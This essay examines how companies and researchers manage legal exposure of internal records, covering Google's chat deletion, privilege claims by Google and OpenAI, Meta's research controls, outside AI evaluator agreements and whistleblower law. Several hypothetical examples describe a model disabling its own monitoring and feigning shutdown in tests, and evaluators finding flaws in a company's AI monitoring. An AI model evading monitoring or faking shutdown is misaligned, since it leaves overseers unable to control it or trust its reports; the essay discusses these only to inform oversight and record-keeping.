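Organisations usually respond to the risk of exposure by deleting messages, copying in lawyers or not writing things down, so that a hostile reader has less to find. Few respond by publishing more. Each of these practices has lawful uses, but Google, OpenAI and Meta have all had to defend such practices in US courts.

### Deletion

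A company may legally delete most of its records most of the time. In 2005 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, because it found the jury instructions too loose. Andersen's staff had shredded documents as an investigation approached. In a passage quoted in *Record Retention and Preservation Measures*, the Court wrote that companies adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that a manager may tell employees to follow a valid policy "under ordinary circumstances".

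A nonprofit can delete every chat after 90 days, whatever its subject, as long as it has no reason to expect a dispute. A thief who breaks into its server then gets three months of chats instead of ten years, and its lawyers have less to read if a subpoena arrives. But if the nonprofit keeps deleting chats on this schedule after a legal hold begins, it destroys evidence.

From 2008, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone switched a conversation to "history on". In its lawsuit over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department (2023) said in a motion that Google should have suspended the deletion in mid-2019, more than a year before the government sued. Google instead left the deletion running and let individual employees choose whether to save their chats. Few if any of those whose records mattered changed the setting, and anyone who changed it halfway through a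 conversation saved only the later messages. According to a further filing by the Justice Department, Google ended the practice just before the government moved for sanctions, and then argued that the government should have noticed sooner. Google denied mishandling evidence.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic messages and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm. The judge may impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the lost messages were unfavourable to the party that lost them or deciding the case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

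In 2023, after hearing witnesses, Judge James Donato found that Google had willfully failed to preserve business chats relevant to a case that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had brought over Google's Play Store, according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). As a remedy, he told the jurors that they could, but need not, assume the missing chats were bad for Google. He called this "reasonable and proportionate", according to Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, which summarises a filing by Google's opponents in another case. The jury found for Epic, but it isn't publicly known how much the instruction affected the verdict.

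Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised web search, imposed no penalty for the chats. He had enough other evidence to decide against Google, so sanctions would not "move the needle", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*. He added that he was not condoning what Google had done. Reuters' *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) quotes his warning that a company that relies on employees to identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema also ruled for the government without needing sanctions, in a case about online advertising, though she thought Google's conduct "may well be sanctionable", as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports.

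Google lost all three cases, but the only consequences of the deletion itself were a jury instruction in one and criticism from the judge in the others. These outcomes are weak evidence that deletion is worth the risk, because the plaintiffs could win without the chats, and we can infer little about what a judge would do if a case depended on missing messages. Nor can we tell from these cases how often deletion works, because a company that deletes the only evidence of wrongdoing may never be sued.

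US agencies have tried to make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know they had to preserve chat messages. On 26 January 2024, according to Covington's *Antitrust Agencies Clarify Their Position on Companies' Preservation Obligations* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission and the antitrust division of the Justice Department announced new wording for the letters and subpoenas they send in investigations. The wording covers workplace tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams and apps with disappearing messages, such as Signal. A Justice Department official warned that failing to produce such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The agencies did not ban the apps, and they described the duty to preserve as longstanding. The department has since archived the announcement, but this does not affect the duty.

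A timer that deletes messages can protect them from thieves, but it can also destroy evidence because it keeps running when a lawsuit is expected. Suppose a safety researcher uses Signal to discuss a flaw in a model's safeguards that her company hasn't fixed. She has a good reason to make messages expire after a week, since anyone who steals her phone will then learn less about the flaw. If a regulator opens an investigation into the flaw the next day, every relevant message that expires afterwards is lost evidence. A thief could still misuse those messages, but the company can meet both needs by switching off the timer and storing them, encrypted, where very few people can open them.

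Researchers outside an AI company usually have more freedom to delete messages. Someone who is not a party to a dispute generally has no duty to preserve messages about it until she receives a subpoena, unless she has reason to expect that she will become involved. If she clears her inbox right after reading about a lawsuit over a model she once tested, she may have trouble showing that the timing was a coincidence.

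Deletion also fails because copies survive. Phil Jones's request that colleagues delete emails became public through a backup server. With chats, the most likely surviving copy is a screenshot, which may preserve only one damaging line. A writer who has deleted the rest cannot show what was left out. OpenAI could answer Musk's extracts from Brockman's journal because Brockman still had the rest of it.

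### Copying in a lawyer

Attorney-client privilege protects more strongly than a protective order, so employees are tempted to copy a lawyer into anything sensitive. Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, states the test that federal courts in New York apply. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer, they must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice.

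If a safety researcher emails a worrying result to her manager and merely copies in the lawyer, attorney-client privilege normally won't protect the email, because she isn't asking for legal advice. Even when she does ask for legal advice, privilege protects only the communication, not the facts in it, so an opponent's lawyer can still ask her under oath what she found.

Google trained employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects, as part of a programme called "Communicate with Care", and they did so "assiduously", in Judge Mehta's word. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged but had to hand them over after a review, ABA Journal reports, so the label delayed disclosure without preventing it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted that he had marked emails privileged "just to indicate that they were confidential", according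 to Ben Edelman. Edelman also quotes Judge Donato, who called Google's use of the label a "frankly astonishing abuse".

OpenAI has had more success, but with drawbacks. Authors and news publishers are suing it in New York for training its models on their work. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis (LibGen). The company turned the books into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the models that came before the first version of ChatGPT. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors want to know why, because messages about the deletion might show that OpenAI knew it had broken the law.

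On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce Slack messages and emails about how it trained its models, deleted the LibGen material and planned to obtain more books. She rejected most of the company's privilege claims because the documents did not qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She left open the harder question of communications between OpenAI's staff and lawyers about the deletion.

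OpenAI's changing explanations made that question harder. The table follows the chronology in Stein's opinion.

| Date | OpenAI's position on why it deleted the datasets |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | It deleted them "due to their non-use" |
| January 2025 | Lawyers were involved in the decision, and further questions are off limits because of privilege |
| May 2025 | The reasons are privileged, but the authors may explore non-use as a cause |
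| June 2025 | It withdraws the two 2024 documents and replaces them with versions that omit non-use |
| July 2025 | It does not believe there are any reasons that are not privileged |

On 24 November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege because it had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons for the deletion, had made its claims a "moving target", and had put its good faith in dispute by denying that it had willfully infringed copyright. OpenAI had to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Wang had read a sample and thought such messages were probably relevant to whether the infringement was willful.

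OpenAI took its objections to Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. At a hearing on 16 January 2026, he said that the company's wavering was "not a good look" but that the messages might still be privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February he set aside Wang's November order and rejected all three of her grounds.

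- "Non-use" did not reveal any lawyer's advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged.
- OpenAI had always claimed privilege over legal advice about the deletion. Its later claim to have no other reasons was "inartful", and its lawyers had been wrong to stop a witness from answering a question about unprivileged facts, but neither lapse justified taking the privilege away.
- Denying an accusation of willful infringement, which the authors have to prove, is different from claiming to have believed in good faith that one was acting lawfully. Only the second opens a company's legal advice to inspection.

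OpenAI told the court that it would not argue that it had believed its conduct was legal, so that it could keep its lawyers' messages private. It may still dispute the facts, but its employees cannot testify that they thought they were within the law. Damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200. For 10,000 works, the totals would be $1.5 billion and $2 million. OpenAI can still avoid liability altogether, for example by persuading the court that training on the books was fair use.

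After Stein's decision, the November order is no longer proof that OpenAI must hand over its lawyers' messages. But the decision did not change the October order, and it does not help employees who discussed the deletion among themselves on Slack.

The case also shows that a company can be criticised both for deleting material and for keeping it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on a legal blog, contrasts Wang's November ruling with a case in which another judge faulted Anthropic for permanently storing pirated books. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Wang was deciding whether the authors could see OpenAI's reasons for deleting the books. She did not hold that the deletion was wrong, and she refused to strip the privilege merely because OpenAI had deleted the datasets when its legal position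 was uncertain.

An AI company that sends all its safety worries to lawyers could face OpenAI's choice in a more serious case. If a model causes an accident and the victims sue, the company may want to prove that its staff took the danger seriously, but it cannot show the court the privileged messages that help it and withhold the rest.

### Not writing it down

Some lawyers advise employees to avoid creating the document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who notices a possible liability in a design and emails his supervisor, thinking he is helping the company. The guide warns that because he knows little law, his email may later implicate his employer "when a lawsuit arises". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a similar 2023 article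 for in-house lawyers, "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

Casper and colleagues argue that this advice makes sense for the company but is bad for everyone else. Courts can obtain written warnings, and companies sometimes lose cases because of them. If no law requires a company to record dangers, it is better off not recording them. Governments that refuse to regulate AI until they see strong evidence of harm will then find little, partly because the firms best placed to gather that evidence had a reason not to gather it.

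Their example of a company that lost is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1981 decision by a California appeals court about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The jury saw Ford's own crash tests and estimates of what it would cost to make the tank safer. The example supports their point less well than they suggest. These papers hurt Ford because it knew about the danger and sold the car without the cheap improvements. If Ford had acted on its crash tests, the same papers would have been good evidence of care.

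Not writing about a danger also gives a company only partial protection, because in a negligence case it can be liable for a danger it should have discovered. But a plaintiff who wants *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, usually has to show that the company knew about the danger or consciously disregarded it, and internal documents are often the best proof. Companies therefore do have an incentive to avoid creating such documents, and it is strongest when they know about a serious risk and do not intend to fix it.

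*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes compulsory documentation as the remedy. Its 15 goals for regulation concern what developers must record and disclose more than what they may build. Developers might have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks and have outsiders do the same, monitor models after release, and document their security and shutdown procedures. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. The goals also include whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

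Under these rules, companies would have less reason to avoid writing risk assessments, because a missing assessment would itself be a breach. Courts could also compare companies' assessments. This is meant to discourage careless ones, since a company whose assessment was much thinner than its competitors' would look negligent. Casper and colleagues expect companies to compete to improve their practices as a result, and call this the "7D effect", for the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined, which included the US, the EU and China, gave courts that power.

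Companies might object that such paperwork is burdensome and could lead to stricter rules later. The paper's reply is that large developers have already promised to do much of it, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, it has served its purpose. That answers the objection about future regulation fairly well. A bigger problem is that a company can meet a reporting duty with a bland document written by lawyers, while its engineers keep their real opinions to phone calls. If every company does this, comparing their reports will reveal nothing. The list deals with this only indirectly, through outside assessors, who can examine the system themselves, and whistleblowers, who can say what the report left out.

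### Research at Meta

Meta is a test case for whether companies behave this way, although the evidence concerns children's safety on social media and in virtual reality (VR), not the dangers of advanced AI. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers, and Congress held hearings.

In September 2025 a group of current and former Meta researchers (four or six, depending on the report) alleged that the company had responded to the scrutiny of 2021 by controlling its research more tightly. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they said lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young VR users. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had led research on young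 people's safety in VR, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Savage said she was told not to study what kinds of harm children were suffering, and that Sattizahn said he was ordered to erase evidence about children in Germany.

The allegations rest partly on documents from the whistleblowers, which are cited in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office. The letter describes guidance that researchers should not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. A company that never asks will have no answers for a leaker to publish or a court to demand, but it also won't know whether its product is making the problem worse.

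Meta rejected the accusation, telling TechCrunch that the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples together to fit a "predetermined and false narrative", and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 VR-related studies on social issues, including youth safety (TechCrunch's *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). That figure is good evidence against a general ban on such research, but not against the narrower claim that lawyers decided which questions researchers could ask and what stayed in the reports. Some of the lawyers' interventions may also have had innocent reasons, since privacy laws restrict what a company may collect and keep about children.

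Courts have reached conflicting results on related conduct in lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain documents from the District's attorney general. She relied on the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, she noted that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their research, specifically to limit Meta's liability. Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

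In January 2026 a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion and declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Emily Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's ruling, and the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the request. The court refused on 16 July 2026 because Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Under that standard, appeal judges can let a ruling stand without agreeing with it.

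Judge Williams found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had sought legal advice to hide its liability or commit fraud. That is much less than proof, and the documents she reviewed concerned social media, so they do not directly confirm what the VR researchers said. Still, she had seen lawyers' messages to researchers, and she described the kind of interference that the whistleblowers alleged in another part of the company. Meta's lawyers probably shaped its research with lawsuits in mind. It is uncertain how much they suppressed and whether they broke the law.

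If the lawyers meant to keep damaging evidence out of court, their instructions to "remove" and "block" backfired in Washington, where they did more harm to Meta's position than a cautious finding about teenagers might have done. Google's training materials had a similar effect. Staff had learned to avoid terms such as "market share" and metaphors about war and sport, so when Mehta found few openly anticompetitive messages in the record, he saw this as a result of the training, not as a sign of innocence.

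### The cost to safety work

A safety team that cannot write "this is dangerous" avoids creating a possible exhibit, but it also loses information that later staff may need. Suppose a researcher tests a new model 200 times and finds that it switches off its own monitoring twice. She tells her manager by phone, because staff have learned not to put such things in writing, and both of them leave the company within a year. Their successors run the same test on the next model and see 14 cases. Without the earlier result, they cannot tell that the rate has risen from 1% to 7%, and they may assume that 7% is normal.

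An outside auditor would have the same trouble, and could not tell whether the managers who released the second model knew about the first result. If the model then hurt someone, a court would have to rely on what former employees remembered and were willing to say, which would put a good deal of pressure on a few people. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) wrote to Meta about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

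The missing record would also hurt people who had been careful. A researcher who had warned her manager could not prove it if the company blamed her, and a manager who had delayed the release for a month to investigate could not show that he had done so. The company would avoid a hostile reading of the warning, but it would lose its best evidence that anyone had taken the warning seriously.

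## Norms that could reduce the damage

People who write frankly about AI risk can also change how they word messages, what they publish before anyone asks for it, and whom they tell about a danger. Each of these norms can be judged by which routes of exposure it helps with, what evidence supports it, and what drawbacks it has. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of any of them, so the evidence comes from a small number of cases and the experience of lawyers who have defended scientists.

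### What individuals can do

The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, a US nonprofit, began in 2011 as an effort to help Michael Mann with his legal costs and now advises researchers generally. Its guides tell scientists to keep work and personal accounts separate, learn what the public-records law covers, and write work emails knowing that a stranger may read them. They also tell scientists who receive a request or a subpoena to delete nothing and get legal advice. This advice is sensible and helps most with compelled disclosure and freedom-of-information requests. But it is based on the cases of people who got into trouble, and those cases don't show how much trouble it prevents. Public-records law can still cover official business conducted from a personal account.

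Keeping private claims consistent with public ones helps however the messages become public, because a hostile reader usually wants to show that the writer said one thing and believed another. When strangers quoted Trenberth's "travesty" email, he could point to a paper that made the same complaint. Sutskever had no similar public statement to point to when recruits read his remark about openness and hiring.

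A researcher can keep her public and private statements consistent without publishing every doubt. If she tells colleagues that she sees a 20% chance of a safeguard failing, she can decline to discuss it with a journalist, but she shouldn't tell the journalist that it is robust. She may have to annoy her employer, and her contract may limit what she can say. She could also become consistent by lowering her private estimate of the risk to match the press release, which would be worse than the inconsistency.

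Criticising arguments instead of people also reduces the damage, however the messages become public. The insults in the East Anglia emails added nothing to the scientists' technical points, but they gave reporters something to quote. Without the phrase "dictator-style praise", Amodei's leaked message about OpenAI would have read more like an argument about safeguards.

Sometimes, however, a person is the right subject. A board deciding whether to trust its chief executive needs to know whether he lied. The writer can describe what he said, when he said it, and how she knows it was false. This takes longer than calling him a liar, but it gives the board something to check.

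### A message about a failed test

A writer can also put the context and her degree of confidence into the message itself. Suppose a safety researcher sends this to a colleague:

> Tuesday's shutdown test was a joke. It pretended to stop and kept going, again. They'll ship it anyway and we'll all cover for them.

Her colleague knows what she means. A stranger could take "a joke" to mean that the staff don't take testing seriously, and "cover for them" as a confession. She could have written:

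> In Tuesday's shutdown test, the model reported that it had stopped but kept running in 3 of 50 trials. I'm about 70% confident that the model is at fault, though a bug in our logging could also explain it. We shouldn't release the model until we've fixed the logging and rerun the test. I'm worried that we'll skip the rerun to meet the launch date, and if we do, we can't tell the public that the model passed.

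The second version is still frank. A newspaper could embarrass the company by quoting any sentence of it, but readers would come away with roughly what she believed. The figures also help her successors see that the problem could be rare or fairly common, because with 3 failures in 50 trials, the standard 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 17%.

A researcher can't stop someone from quoting only half of a sentence, as the judge did with Brockman's line about a lie. Wording a message more fully mainly makes such a cut easier to expose, if somebody still has the original.

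The rewriting also lost some evidence. Without the word "again", the message no longer shows that the model had failed in this way before, which may be the most important thing in it. "They'll ship it anyway" was a prediction about particular managers, but the new version mentions a launch date instead. If a manager had told her that the date would not move whatever the test found, she should say so and name him. "We'll all cover for them" may have been exasperation, or may have referred to something that had already happened. The rewriting also removed her anger, which showed her colleague how serious she thought the problem was.

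A better rewrite would restore the mention of the earlier failure and anything she knew about the managers' intentions. It would take her several minutes, while the original took ten seconds. The extra time is reasonable for a message that records a test result or accuses somebody, but rough ideas don't need it. Few people could write like this all day, and a team that tried would end up guessing about imagined readers, which Salamon warned against.

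Labelling speculative posts takes little effort. Many LessWrong writers open with an "epistemic status", a line on how sure they are and how much work they have done. This mainly helps when somebody rediscovers a public post, because a fair reader who follows the link will see the label at once. There is little evidence that it restrains an unfair reader, who can leave it out when quoting the post. The title matters more because it appears wherever the post is linked, and Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" title misled even regular readers. One drawback of labels is that a writer may feel free to make a reckless claim because he has called it speculative.

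### Publishing before anyone asks

Organisations can publish their data, methods and known weaknesses before anyone demands them. Doing so would probably have helped the University of East Anglia more than any change in its scientists' manners, because its first unhelpful replies had helped provoke a campaign of data requests.

What researchers publish can be quite basic. The Independent Climate Change Email Review (the Russell review) released the code for its temperature calculation as example code, without warranty or support, but it was enough for a critic to check the result.

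An AI company has more to lose by publishing, since competitors can copy its methods and attackers can study its safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify what a company can safely disclose. It covers the models that outsiders know least about, those a company uses for its own research and engineering. California and the EU already require some reporting on the risks of internal use, but the rules don't specify which facts about these models a company must disclose.

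The list covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. For example, a company would say whether its models usually run without human steering for minutes, hours or days. It would also say what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it.

Figures like these would make leaked remarks easier to judge. Suppose an engineer's message says "nobody reads this code any more". If the company has already reported that experts review 30% of the changes, readers can tell that the engineer was exaggerating a known weakness, but if it has claimed 95%, the message is a reason to investigate.

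Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such disclosures could reveal research strategy or push competitors to automate faster. They usually propose publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. This works fairly well for trade secrets, but it doesn't remove the embarrassment of reporting a risky practice, which they concede may never fully go away. They argue that the company still benefits from finding the problem early, but a company that expects a lawsuit may not agree.

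However complete the list, public disclosure also requires outsiders to trust that the answers are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want independent auditors to interview staff and see training processes, governance records and other confidential material. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full reports, while the public would get summaries or redacted versions. They also propose *safe harbours*, legal protections for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

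The paper describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two are not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. This makes their admission about the top two levels more believable, because it limits what such organisations can promise.

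### Rules for talking to outside experts

An outside expert who reads the whole thread alongside the test logs is far less likely to misread one line than a journalist who has only that line. Consulting outside experts can also make leaks less tempting, because it gives employees somewhere to take their concerns. But employees need to know what they may say. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the company to set out how staff may work with safety organisations.

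Written rules on sharing documents could name the approved apps and the person who checks for trade secrets, and set a deadline for answering requests to share something. They could also require staff to keep a copy of what they sent. An employee accused of a leak could then show what she had disclosed, and the company could show what she had agreed to. The evidence for this comes from a single bitter dispute, and many of its facts remain unknown. Written rules also slow consultation, and a company that dislikes scrutiny can write them so narrowly that almost every useful conversation breaks them.

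In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and evaluators were having a related argument about how much an evaluator working inside a company could publish. OpenAI had said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reported outside evaluators' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

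Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in private negotiations on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

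Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. A week later, METR and Redwood described a pilot they had completed at OpenAI over the summer. The table compares the terms of the two arrangements, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

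| Term | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees, with company computers and office space | One researcher from each organisation, accompanied on site, from 21 July to 11 August |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | A test of the monitoring system only, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises |
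| Publication | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them | OpenAI received a 61-page report; the public received a broad summary |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether they were justified | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions |

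Anthropic's terms are clearly better for members of the public who want to know what is missing. But they are promises about work that had only just started under the new arrangement, whereas the OpenAI pilot had already found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. METR is also the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has the lowest of the three access levels and needs approval to publish.

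The exclusion for privileged information matters as well as the one for architecture. It is reasonable, but it gives employees who want to hide a worry from evaluators another reason to copy a lawyer on their messages.

OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Its redactions in the pilot do not fit easily with that statement, although Hindustan Times reported that METR did say OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, so the evaluators could evidently disclose that much. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

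In November OpenAI agreed terms with four evaluators. According to ITPro, it promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and conversations with staff. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Under an unusual term in its announcement, quoted by thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

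This term protects employees and the company from an evaluator who turns a casual remark into a finding. It also lets OpenAI withhold undocumented facts that staff know. If the refusal were published, readers would know that something was missing, but not what. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, so Apollo may never hear from those with concerns. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the term appears in Apollo's announcement.

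Evaluators have developed a good way to deal with redactions. METR (2026) compared the public version of an Anthropic risk report with the unredacted original in March 2026, and judged whether the redactions' scope and stated reasons were acceptable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the redactions, but they no longer have to rely on the company's.

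Evaluators create new records and new places to steal them from. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An opponent in a lawsuit could also subpoena an evaluator's notes. Keeping devices on the company's premises reduces the risk of theft, but it leaves the evaluator with less of its own record if the company later disputes the evaluator's findings.

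### After a selective leak

An organisation that expects selective quotation can prepare to publish the full exchange. This helps most with leaks and lawsuit exhibits, and somewhat with theft if the organisation still has its own copy. OpenAI did this with parts of Brockman's journal a day after the judge's ruling, whereas the University of East Anglia had to wait months for the Russell report.

Before an organisation publishes a thread, someone has to know where the records are and have the authority to release them. A lawyer has to check that publication would not waive privilege or breach a protective order. The people in the thread should get a chance to object, and the organisation should remove the names of outsiders unconnected to the dispute. OpenAI did not remove the names of the donors whom Musk complained about in Brockman's notes.

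An organisation that publishes excerpts from private communications should include the passages that hurt it and mark every omission. OpenAI could have shown the unpublished parts of Brockman's journal to an outsider acceptable to its critics. The outsider could then have stated whether the missing lines changed the meaning, as METR does with redacted reports. Such a review might take a day or two for a short thread, but it would be much harder for thousands of emails.

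Quickly publishing a full exchange doesn't help a writer whose full text is as bad as the extract, as with Bostrom's email. A brief apology or correction is better in that case. An organisation that promises to publish full exchanges will also look guilty whenever it declines to, even if its only reason is to protect an employee's privacy.

### Reports with many authors

An international report on AI risks poses a harder problem, because its writers' emails fall under many different laws. The writers could agree at the start which messages are part of the official record, where to keep them and for how long. This would prevent much confusion when a request arrives, but it would not exempt the other messages. A public body has to apply its own law to everything it holds, including emails the writers have agreed to call informal.

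Researchers can also move serious disputes out of email and into a formal review. The IPCC, for example, circulates drafts to experts and governments, who comment on particular lines, and the authors have to respond to each comment. Review editors, who do not write the chapter, check that the authors have dealt with the comments properly. The panel keeps the drafts confidential during the review, then publishes them with the comments and replies after it accepts the report. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received 78,007 comments.

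One comment on the 2007 report shows how this helps. McIntyre reviewed the draft and asked the authors to show Briffa's tree-ring series to its end instead of stopping it at 1960. They refused, saying they would discuss the divergence in the text but thought it inappropriate to show the recent part of the series. A critic can fairly call that a poor answer, but he can quote it along with the authors' reason without relying on a stolen email.

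The process has drawbacks. Authors spend months writing replies, often to trivial points. When the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010, it recommended that authors concentrate on the most significant comments. People also word comments differently when they know the public will read them, and some will settle their main disagreements by phone. Comments on AI risks may contain trade secrets or describe a way to misuse a model, so their publishers would have to redact some of them and say why.

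The process also does not prevent leaks. In December 2012 a registered reviewer, Alec Rawls, posted a draft of the next IPCC report online and claimed that the IPCC had conceded in one sentence that the sun played a much larger role in global warming. Steven Sherwood, a lead author of the relevant chapter, answered publicly that the chapter's conclusion was the opposite. Readers could check this at once because Rawls had posted the whole draft.

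Sherwood knew the text and was free to speak about it. A report's authors should choose someone like this in advance, along with a deputy in another time zone, and give both access to the draft history. After the IPCC responded slowly to the error about Himalayan glaciers, the InterAcademy Council similarly recommended that the panel plan for rapid answers and set guidelines on who could speak for it. The main danger is that having an approved spokesperson becomes a reason to silence everyone else. Authors who disagree with the spokesperson's answer should remain free to say so under their own names.

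The International AI Safety Report already collects comments from outside reviewers and government-nominated experts, but does not appear to publish them with replies. It could start by publishing comments and replies on the main disputes in each chapter, which would be far less work than answering tens of thousands of comments.

### Protected reports

An employee who has found a danger may need to disclose confidential information to someone who can act on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who do this if they work for a developer of the most powerful models and their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them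 sign a contract that forbids it.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*, or that the company has broken SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

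The researcher in the invented example would probably struggle to show a catastrophic danger from 3 failures in 50 trials. But if the company announced that the model always shuts down on command, and that claim was relevant to catastrophic risk, she could report the announcement as a possible breach. Her message with the figures would be much better evidence than the phrase "a joke".

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it, and brief their directors on reports every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Reports to the attorney general under these provisions are exempt from California's public-records law.

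The law does not protect contractors, or engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, although they may be the first to notice a problem. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to organisations such as METR, so it would not have settled whether the three researchers OpenAI dismissed were allowed to talk to outside experts.

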